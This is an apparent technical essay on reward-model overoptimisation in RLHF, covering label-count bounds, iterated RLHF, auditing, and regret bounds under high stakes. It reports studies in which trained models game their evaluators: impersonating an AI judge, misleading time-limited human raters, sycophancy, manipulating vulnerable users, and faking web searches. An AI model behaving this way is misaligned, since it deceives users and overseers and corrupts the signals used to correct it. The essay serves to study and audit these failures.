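Let $f=t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the true reward of the chosen response and $t$ is any positive number. Under the base policy $R$ is Gaussian, so the last term is $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives $\Delta\le K/t+t\sigma^2/2$. This bound is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

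For the labels, note that $M$ comparisons involve at most 2$M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others earns $\mu$ on average. The gain therefore cannot exceed the average of $Z$, the largest value of $R-\mu$ among the labelled relevant responses, or zero if they are all below average. Since $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ over those responses,

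$$\mathbb E[Z]\le\frac1t\ln\mathbb E\big[e^{tZ}\big]\le\frac{\ln(1+2pM)}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2},$$

and the best $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$.

The second bound does not depend on how many outputs the reward model scores, because the scores are calculated from the labels and scoring more outputs adds no information. With 300,000 comparisons and $p=0.001$, the labels limit the gain to about 3.6 standard deviations. Best-of-$N$ has enough divergence to reach this limit at about 1,600 candidates, and drawing a million would not raise the limit.

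Aouad and colleagues also show that, for large $M$ and $K$, developers can come within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the bound, even if the labels are noisy. The developers take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, compare every pair once and use the resulting ranking.

The ceiling depends on rewards being independent. A real reward model generalises, so a label on one reply also affects the scores of similar replies. If true reward were a weighted sum of ten known features, a few thousand comparisons could be enough to estimate the weights accurately, and the model could then rank millions of unlabelled replies. We therefore need experiments to test whether the formula describes real reward models.

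### What 500 times as many labels bought

Aouad and colleagues labelled comparisons with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of them. They tested each trained model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$N$ reached for any $N$. They repeated the test with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the exact ones, and with the ideal KL-penalised policy in place of best-of-$N$.

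They then fitted curves of the form $a+bf(M)$ to ten reward models in each setting. The table shows the share of variation, $R^2$, that each of four choices of $f$ explains.

| Reward model | Labels | Optimisation | $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | $\ln M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | Best-of-$N$ | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noisy | Best-of-$N$ | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
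| 1.7B | noisy | Best-of-$N$ | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | exact | KL penalty | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is much weaker. The two fit about equally well for the smallest reward model, and $\log M$ fits slightly better with noisy labels. $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits better for the larger models trained on exact labels.

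Either way, returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from 2.53 to 3.55, a factor of about 1.4. The measured gain can rise by a different factor because the fit has an intercept, but the intercept cancels when comparing one increase with another. If the fit continues to hold, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would add about 30 per cent as much as the earlier 500-fold increase did. With a plain logarithm, it would add 37 per cent as much.

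A support desk could use such a curve to decide when to stop collecting labels. Suppose that going from 600 to 300,000 labels raises the share of solved problems by 10 percentage points, and the desk will serve 10 million customers with the resulting system. At 10,000 labels, one more label adds about 16 solved problems. At 300,000, it adds about half a solved problem. The slope differs between tasks, so the desk would have to estimate it by training reward models on parts of its own data.

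The experiment increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The results don't show whether developers would gain more by spreading the same number of labels over more prompts, with fewer comparisons for each.

The theory explains why returns diminish but not why true reward falls. The construction that nearly attains the bound scores each response by its expected true reward given all the labels. For any policy that relies only on those labels, the average score then equals the average true reward, taken over all rewards consistent with the labels. With such a calibrated reward model, stronger optimisation would make true reward level off rather than decline. Real reward models can do worse because they may give very high scores to unlabelled outputs when the labels justify only an average score.

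### Labelling in rounds

Developers don't have to collect all their labels from the base policy. They can spread them over several rounds, a procedure known as iterated or online reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each round goes as follows:

1. Sample outputs from the current policy.
2. Collect true labels for some of them.
3. Refit the reward model, usually on all the labels so far.
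4. Optimise the policy against the new reward model.

Optimisation makes overrated outputs common, so they appear in the next round's labels. If the reward model overrates long apologies, the support desk's policy will soon apologise at length, and labellers can mark those replies down. But if every reply in the new sample contains a long apology, comparing them won't show whether long apologies help, so some pairs must include a reply without one.

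Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of this procedure from their curve for reinforcement learning. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the final reward rises by $\beta d\ln k$. Four rounds would bring twice the benefit of two. The formula cannot hold for arbitrarily many rounds. Repeating the procedure also does not reduce the part of the reward model's error that $\alpha$ already includes, such as random noise in the scores.

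Scores that are too low are still hard to correct, as they are under bandit feedback. Suppose answer A works for 60 per cent of customers and answer B for 80 per cent, but the reward model scores A at 0.60 and B at 0.50. A desk that always sends the top-scoring answer sees A work 60 per cent of the time, as predicted, and never gets a reason to try B.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out exactly when a learner that always picks the apparently best option gets stuck like this. They call a mistaken reward function a decoy if the option it ranks highest is not really the best but earns exactly the reward the function predicts, so observing that option can never disprove the decoy. For a finite set of possible reward functions, they prove that regret grows only logarithmically if the set contains no decoy. If it contains one, and the learner starts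 with one observation of each option, the learner has some chance, possibly small, of picking the decoy's top option forever, which makes expected regret grow in proportion to $T$.

Decoys exist for almost all problems in which rewards are linear in the options' features and every round is alike. Varied prompts can remove them, because if the feature that makes B good also matters for other questions, labels on those questions can reveal B's value. Slivkins and colleagues show that this works for linear rewards when the prompts are diverse enough, but it usually fails when the only structure is that nearby options have similar rewards.

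### Guarantees for repeated labelling

Policies trained with a KL penalty keep some randomness, so they still sometimes sample outputs that the reward model underrates. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show that with rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty of strength $1/\eta$, every policy that could be optimal gives each output at least $e^{-\eta}$ times its base probability. The learner can therefore follow its current reward estimates without adding a bonus for uncertainty. In each round it compares one output of the current policy with one of the base policy, and its regret over $T$ rounds grows only like $\ln T$.

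This regret is measured on reward minus the KL penalty, so the comparator is a random policy close to the base policy. The bound also assumes the set of candidate reward functions contains the true one, and it includes a factor of $e^{\eta}$, which is about 22,000 for a penalty of 0.1. An answer that the base policy writes once in 10,000 attempts might then appear only once in 220 million, so the guarantee could take a very long time to become useful.

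*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) obtains a stronger result by measuring regret only on the answer that the reward model ranks first. The policy still randomises while it collects labels, but the regret calculation excludes this randomness. Total regret then stays below a fixed limit however long the loop runs.

The argument assumes that, for almost every prompt, the best answer beats all others by at least a fixed margin. A reward model that picks wrong answers then fits the preferences worse than the true reward by at least some minimum amount. The KL penalty keeps every output possible, so labels on the current policy's outputs can reveal this difference. The probability that a wrong model still fits best falls exponentially with the number of labels, and the sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite.

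The limit can be very large because, with pairwise comparisons, it contains a factor of $e^{8\eta B}$, where $B$ is the largest distance of any reward from the base policy's average. For $\eta=10$ and $B=0.5$, the factor is about $2\times10^{17}$. The fixed margin is also a strong assumption for text, since moving a comma in the best answer produces another that is almost as good. Kang argues that developers can treat such answers as the same. In the simulation, regret fell almost to zero within 100 rounds, but the simulation had only six possible answers and the base policy chose each equally often.

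Large differences in reward are also hard to measure from comparisons. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) explains that earlier online methods work well only when the reward scale is small. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer whose reward is 10 higher than its rival's loses about once in 22,000 comparisons, and one whose reward is 12 higher loses about once in 163,000. Labellers would need tens of thousands of comparisons to tell these two gaps apart. The paper's algorithm explores actively, and the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially with the reward scale.

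*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest case for collecting labels in rounds. It studies DPO trained in each round on new comparisons of the current policy's outputs. If the first batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the target and produces the relevant outputs more often. The next batch is then more informative, which brings the policy closer still.

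Fresh sampling needs a number of comparisons proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, while any method that samples only from the base policy needs a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore doubles the number of comparisons with fresh sampling and multiplies it by 100 without it. Both totals are also proportional to a coverage coefficient, so both methods need many comparisons when the base policy rarely writes good answers. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a target policy that a linear model of known features can represent exactly.

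### Experiments with fresh labels

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. After the first round, strong optimisation pushed the gold reward below its starting level. By the fourth, the gold reward stayed positive even at high divergence, although a little overoptimisation remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

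Training the reward model on the pooled labels from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest 1,000 labels still gave a large improvement over the first round, which suggests that fresh labels help even when the number of labels stays the same. Restarting the policy from its original state in each round was the safest choice. Policies that continued from an overoptimised predecessor often failed to recover, because their outputs had lost most of their variety and no longer included those that a better reward model would have scored highly.

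Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report a much larger reduction in the number of labels needed. They trained a 9-billion-parameter language model under four schedules: all labels from the base policy, a new policy after every 25,600 labels, an update after every 64 labels, and frequent updates with pairs chosen for their uncertainty. The last schedule needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the results of 200,000 base-policy labels.

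With frequent updates, performance collapsed after some number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, which slightly weakened the push away from disfavoured outputs and slightly strengthened the push towards favoured ones. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse but gave worse results.

They also project that a million labels would match a billion labels from the base policy, a 1,000-fold saving. This projection extends the base-policy curve to 5,000 times the largest number of labels they tested, so it is much less certain than the tenfold saving. A reward model supplied all the labels and also judged the results. Its choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, though human choices may not.

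These savings are consistent with the $\sqrt{\ln M}$ ceiling, which assumes that rewards are independent. Aouad and colleagues fix the pairs in advance and leave adaptive labelling to future work, but adaptive choice could not raise the ceiling in their model. This is because an unlabelled response is a fresh random draw whatever the earlier labels were, and $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses. Fresh labels can do better in practice because real rewards are not independent, so what labellers liked in one answer helps the policy write better answers for the next round.

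### Random or uncertain pairs

Developers who can't label every possible comparison have to choose which pairs to label. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends pairs of answers with similar rewards. This follows from the Bradley-Terry model, in which a comparison gives about 2.4 times as much statistical information about the difference in rewards when the two rewards are equal as when they differ by 2, and about 14 times as much as when they differ by 4.

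*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found nearly the opposite. Its best methods paired a strong answer with one they predicted to be much weaker. Earlier methods from bandit theory often compared two strong answers and produced worse training data than random selection.

An average prediction near 50 per cent can have two causes, which may explain part of this disagreement. Suppose five reward models predict the winner of a comparison. If all of them give the first answer a 50 per cent chance, the two answers are probably about equally good, and another label will change little. If their predictions average 50 per cent but range from 10 to 90, a label will show that some of the models are wrong. Asghari and colleagues choose pairs on which the models disagree, using an ensemble of 100 small output networks on one shared language model. For a question about the sentiment of a text, their method chose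 the pair "positive" and "Neutral." over the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested a different rule with online DPO. The rule selects the prompts on which the policy's answers are least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implied reward. Models with up to 7 billion parameters won no more comparisons when trained this way than when trained on randomly selected pairs, and each cycle of labelling and training took about 20 times as long. The labels came from other models and were cheap. With human labellers who need minutes per comparison, the extra computing time would matter less, but the rule would still have to improve the results to justify it.

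The rule did prevent some failures. With one of the judges, random selection lowered the small language model Gemma-2B's scores on standard ability tests by 9.6 percentage points on average, mostly because a few runs collapsed. Pairs selected by the rule left the scores unchanged. The benefit was much smaller for the other two models in that comparison.

It is unclear from these results whether uncertainty is worth measuring. Oh and colleagues used neither a separate reward model nor disagreement between reward models. Asghari and colleagues used both, and found that training without a reward model was not competitive. Random selection is a sensible default, and a developer who has an ensemble of reward models can use a small part of the labeling budget to compare it with selection by disagreement.

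No rule can select an answer that is missing from the candidates, and Asghari and colleagues draw only 16 responses per prompt. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a similar problem with earlier online methods, which either left the language model unchanged or did nothing to encourage novel responses. To find good answers that the reward model scores too low, a support desk can set aside some labels for replies from the base policy, other language models and its own staff.

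## Checking for harm that the reward model does not register

More labels make a reward model better at predicting labels. For example, if a support desk's customers mark answers "solved" before trying them, the reward model learns to predict those marks. The desk cannot find out how many problems it actually solved by collecting more of these marks.

### How scores can improve while results get worse

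Suppose the desk trains its policy for another month, with these results.

| | Average score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | 0.80 | 70% |
| Policy before training | 0.60 | 60% |
| Policy after training | 0.78 | 50% |

Surrogate regret falls from 0.20 to 0.02 per customer, while true regret doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. The reward model's scores used to match the policy's results on average, but now they are 0.28 too high. A dashboard built on the reward model would show a higher average score, more answers above the threshold for sending, and a policy that beats its predecessor in most comparisons. Testing on new questions would not reveal the problem, because the same reward model would score those answers.

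Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, recorded this pattern on mathematics problems with known answers. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with a weaker language model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was right, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. On held-out problems, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at about 73 per cent and then fell.

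The policy had learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, it did this about 90 per cent of the time, and by 60 per cent of the way through, it almost always did. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The judge was a prompted language model rather than a reward model trained on comparisons, but its votes served the same purpose. Without the known answers, the researchers could not have told when to stop training.

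### Two layers of error

Let $h(y)$ be the average label that output $y$ would get from the people who supply the labels, on the same scale as the true reward. The reward model's error then splits in two:

$$s(y)-r(y)=\underbrace{\big[s(y)-h(y)\big]}_{\text{model's departure from its labels}}+\underbrace{\big[h(y)-r(y)\big]}_{\text{labels' departure from what matters}}.$$

Suppose a reward model scores an answer 0.90, and 80 per cent of customers mark it "solved", but it solves the problem for only 50 per cent. Of the 0.40 error in the score, 0.10 comes from the reward model and 0.30 from the marks. Collecting more marks would expose only the 0.10, because the new marks would overstate success by the same 0.30. A doubly robust correction based on them would converge to 0.80, and EXP3, which uses no reward model, would learn to favour answers that customers mark "solved".

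Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that the second layer remains even with unlimited labels and a reward model flexible enough to fit them exactly. They study sycophancy, meaning here agreement with a user's false belief. For each pair of replies, one agreeing with the user and one correcting them, they take the log-odds that labellers prefer the agreeing reply, then average over pairs. If Bradley-Terry describes the preferences and this average is positive, the learned reward is higher on average for agreement, and light optimisation makes agreement more common.

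A mild bias in labellers' choices can produce a large bias in the trained policy. Suppose labellers choose the reply that agrees with the user 60 per cent of the time, and the replies do not otherwise differ. The fitted reward model then scores the agreeing reply higher by $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If the base policy agreed with the user's mistake 20 per cent of the time, the trained policy would do so about 94 per cent of the time.

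The average also depends on how strong the preferences are. Suppose agreement wins 60 per cent of comparisons against nine-tenths of the corrections, but only 1 per cent against the remaining tenth, which are excellent. The average log-odds are then about −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections higher than agreement on average, even though agreement beats most of them.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. As $N$ grew, best-of-$N$ made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The average over all prompts could therefore look stable even as sycophancy increased on a large minority of them.

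### Evaluators who approved wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured both layers with human evaluators. They distinguish correctness ($r$), the approval of evaluators with limited time ($h$), and the reward used in training ($s$). In one task, the model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. In the other, it wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

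The results in the table are percentages, except the rise in approval, which is in percentage points. The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | False approvals, before | False approvals, after | All evaluation errors, before | All evaluation errors, after | Rise in approval |
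|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0 | 65.1 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7 | 70.2 | 40.8 | 48.2 | 9.4 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6 | 47.9 | 31.3 | 45.7 | 14.3 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. When the researchers trained on correctness itself, it did improve, and false approvals rose much less.

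The programming result shows why checking a reward against its labels is not enough. In a pilot study, evaluators typically tested a program with two or three simple inputs, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated at 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. By that standard the first layer of error was small. But training produced wrong programs that were harder to read and, in the examples the researchers describe, passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's full test set.

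The reading results are now much weaker evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the passages had been cut to a small fraction of their length in training. GPT-4o estimated that this made 86 to 88 per cent of the questions unanswerable. The reward models never received the passages. When a policy cannot find the right answer and the reward model cannot recognise it, the policy can only increase its reward by arguing more persuasively.

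Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward model, using complete passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again, it learned little, though accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human evaluation. About a third of the problem descriptions in the programming data were also cut short, a milder version of the same fault.

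*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, says it would be somewhat surprising if this accounted for most of the programming effect. In a reply on the same page, Wen and colleagues argue that truncation is common in training software and that people with little time cannot check long articles either.

The human measurements still matter because the evaluators approved more wrong answers even though they had the passages. This is evidence that training on a signal that does not register correctness can produce answers that also mislead people who could have checked them. It is only weak evidence of how often well-built training does this. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive to mislead exists, and dispute only how strongly standard training on annotators' judgements leads models to act on it.

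Other experiments have found that approval can rise while honesty falls. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80 per cent of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating after RLHF. On a test involving a marketplace, the same training increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true).

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them. The models behaved well with everyone else, so a check of average behaviour would probably miss the manipulation.

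### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data.

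Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and in some cases memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour before the launch:

- Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test sets, generally looked good. None of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy.
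- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new model, and they seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. The hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, as some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

OpenAI followed the users' ratings and launched the new version. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from early usage and internal signals that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

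In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In the later account, it said that problems such as deception, hallucination and poor personality can now block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

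The case fits the second layer of error. The A/B tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they overlapped with the new reward signal. An answer that won approval by flattery would have scored well on both. The testers' unease, which was justified, came from a different kind of judgement.

But this case does not establish how large the reward error was, or even that the thumbs signal caused the problem. OpenAI published no reward scores or measure of harm, and it did not report retraining the model without the new signal. It made several changes at once and calls its explanation an early assessment. A poor balance between otherwise good signals could have produced a similar result. Outsiders also cannot tell from the model's flattery how accurately the reward predicted users' ratings, because a reward that predicted them perfectly might also have taught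 the model to flatter.

### Habits that a reward taught by accident

OpenAI's models began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors increasingly often, according to *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI could trace much of the pattern to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its uses of "goblin".

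To find the cause, OpenAI compared training outputs that contained these words with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score outputs with the creature words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited. That reward applied only when the model was instructed to be nerdy, but its use of these words grew at nearly the same relative rate without those instructions. Some of the model's outputs then became training data for later models, which reinforced the habit.

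OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor, although it never had that personality. Correcting a reward does not undo what a model has already learned from it, so an audit has to continue after the correction.

Mentioning goblins does little harm, but a reward can teach deception in the same way. An OpenAI passage quoted by Jayjader, a forum commenter, describes a training bug that rewarded GPT-5.1 for superficial use of its web tool. The model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. This accounted for most of its deceptive behaviour in deployment.

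### How to run an audit

An audit needs outputs from the current policy and a way of labelling them that does not share the weaknesses of the usual labels. The support desk could run one every month and after every update:

1. Draw a random sample of the answers that customers received.
2. Draw an extra sample from the answers with the highest scores, since selection favours overrated ones.
3. Collect the usual label, the customer's mark, for every answer in both samples.
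4. Have an engineer who does not know the score or the mark run each answer on a copy of the customer's system. The engineer records whether it fixes the problem and whether it damages anything else.
5. Calculate two gaps in each sample: the average score minus the average mark, and the average mark minus the engineers' average result.
6. If the first gap grows, retrain the reward model on fresh marks. If the second grows, stop optimising for those marks, return to an earlier policy if necessary, and change how the desk collects labels.

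A change of less than about 0.07 in either average gap between two audits of 400 random answers each could be due to chance. The desk should also keep the engineers' results out of training, or at least hold some back, because a policy optimised for the audit would learn to exploit the audit's weaknesses too.

When nobody can check an answer by running it, auditors can give experts more time or wait to see what happens. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, searched ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, then had reasoning models look for a cause. Conversations with these signs were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. In one, the user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, but the code deleted entire rows, which became apparent only when the user ran it and complained.

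Sheahan uses customers' mood to decide where to look for harm, but does not train the model to improve their mood. Mood can miss some harm because a customer who enjoys flattery may show no distress, so a random sample should include satisfied customers too.

Language models can also help human or AI judges find faults. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a second player tried to persuade the judge that each solution was wrong. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for training on the known answers. But critics without a word limit won almost every time by writing at length, and with a weakened judge, even critics under a word limit invented quotations. The experiment used critics in training rather than in auditing, so a desk that wants their help should first test them on answers whose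 quality it already knows.

Before a model is released, there are no customer conversations to sample. The OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* proposes simulating them, because ordinary test suites may be too narrow to cover all the uses that could trigger misbehaviour.

### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose an audit of $n$ random answers finds no harmful one. If the real harm rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean result would be $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of $p$ or higher with 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be at most 5 per cent, so

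$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

To show with 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below 1 in 1,000, an audit needs about 3,000 labels, none of which finds harm. If the audit does find harm, it needs more labels.

| Harmful answers found | Random labels needed to put the rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

The desk has to choose the sample size beforehand. Suppose it stops at 3,000 labels if none shows harm, but extends the audit to 4,700 if it finds one harmful answer. A policy that harms exactly 1 customer in 1,000 would then pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

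A good policy can also fail the check. If its real rate of harm is 1 in 3,000, well within the limit, a sample of 3,000 is clean only 37 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance of a clean sample, the real rate would have to be about 1 in 60,000.

These figures assume that the auditors recognise every harmful answer. If they miss 47.9 per cent of harmful answers, the rate at which Wen's evaluators missed wrong programs after training, the desk needs about 5,750 clean labels. At the 70.2 per cent miss rate for reading answers, it needs about 10,000. If the auditors never recognise some kind of harm, a larger sample will not reveal it, so a few hundred careful labels may reveal more harm than thousands of quick ones.

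The rate of harm can also be low overall but high in a small group. If 2 per cent of customers are vulnerable in the way Williams and Carroll describe, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 60 of them. Even if none of the 60 has come to harm, the rate in that group could still be almost 5 per cent. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, the desk would need to label 3,000 answers from that group and find no harm in any of them. Unless it can identify these customers in advance, it would have to label about 150,000 random answers to get that many.

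Oversampling the highest-scoring answers reduces the number of labels needed to find harm that optimisation has selected. Suppose 5 per cent of the answers in the top 1 per cent by score are harmful and no others are, so the overall rate is 1 in 2,000. A random sample of 3,000 answers would contain no harmful ones about 22 per cent of the time, while a random sample of 100 from the top 1 per cent would contain none only about 0.6 per cent of the time.

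To estimate the overall rate, the desk must weight each group by its share of all answers. If 5 of the 100 answers checked from the top 1 per cent are harmful, that group's harmful answers make up an estimated 0.05 per cent of all answers. The desk then adds the weighted rate from the rest. Without the random sample, it would know nothing about the other 99 per cent, where the reward model may give harmful answers ordinary scores.

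The same principle works for a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling, which draws outputs from a distribution where harm is more common and then reweights the results. Estimating the probability of a rare harm this way takes fewer samples, but someone still has to recognise the harmful outputs.

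## Judging whether a regret bound is enough for the stakes

Even if an audit of 3,000 random answers finds no harmful ones, it can't rule out nine or ten among 10,000 customers. The support desk can apologise and try again if a harmful answer leaves a program that won't start, but even one is unacceptable if it erases a company's only copy of its accounts. Regret bounds have the same weakness, because they limit only total regret.

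### How a total can hide a disaster

Suppose one answer in 10,000 rounds destroys data, for a loss of 1,000. That answer adds an average of only 0.1 per round to the regret, the same as a small error that loses the desk 0.1 on every customer.

The earlier bounds assume rewards between 0 and 1, which excludes such a loss. If rewards can fall to −1,000, Hedge's bound becomes 1,001 times as large. For 1,000 answers and 10,000 rounds, it rises from 186 to about 186,000, or almost 19 per round, when no answer can earn more than 1. Reducing it to 0.1 per round takes about 346 million rounds, and the total would still allow more than 34,000 disasters. Rescaling the rewards to between 0 and 1 doesn't help, because solving an ordinary problem would then be worth only about 0.001, and a reward-model error of 0.05 would equal a loss of 50 on the original scale.

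Good results on ordinary rounds can also offset failures on important ones. Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a predictor that is much better than people at trivial details. It gains a point for each detail it gets right and loses a point whenever it ruins a prediction that matters. Suppose 100 of the desk's 10,000 customers are about to lose data. The comparator solves 70 per cent of all problems, while the learner solves 75 per cent of the routine ones and none of the 100 urgent ones. The learner solves 7,425 problems in total and the comparator solves 7,000, so the learner's regret is −425.

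Christiano's remedy is a stronger comparator, such as a person who can consult the learner but uses their own judgement on important decisions. Together they would solve 7,495 problems, so the learner's regret against them would be 70. Hedge's bound of 186 is too loose to rule the behaviour out, which would take a bound below 70. Christiano finds this approach unsatisfying.

### The low-stakes argument

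In 2021, Christiano described when a bound on total regret is enough. He calls a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. In such a setting, developers care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

The argument compares the system with an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend. Let $U_t(y)$ be the total value to expect if the system returns $y$ in round $t$ and behaves as intended in every later round. Lasting consequences of $y$ therefore count in $U_t(y)$. Let $y_t$ be the system's actual output and $y_t^*$ the aligned model's. Since $U_t$ already assumes good behaviour from the next round on,

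$$U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)=U_t(y_t).$$

Adding up the losses from single decisions then cancels everything except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(y_t^*)-U_t(y_t)\big]=U_1(y_1^*)-U_T(y_T).$$

The right-hand side is the value of behaving well throughout minus the value of what the system really did. The left-hand side has the form of a regret, so online learning can limit it. If no single decision can change the total value by more than $\rho$, and a decision affects the system's training only $k$ rounds later, the target is a loss of order

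$$\rho k\sqrt T.$$

Future prompts don't have to resemble today's. When prompts change, the system may do badly for a while, but it adapts as the developers keep retraining it on the new ones. Suppose a software update makes the old answers wrong, and the desk retrains after every 100 customers. The system may fail 100 customers before the next retraining, for a total loss of at most 100 if each failure is a loss of 1. If an outdated command can destroy data, a loss of 1,000, the same delay can lead to a total loss of 100,000.

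Whether the bound is useful depends on the size of $\rho k$. With a constant of 1, a million rounds and a delay of 100, the bound is 0.1 per round when $\rho$ is 1 and 100 per round when $\rho$ is 1,000.

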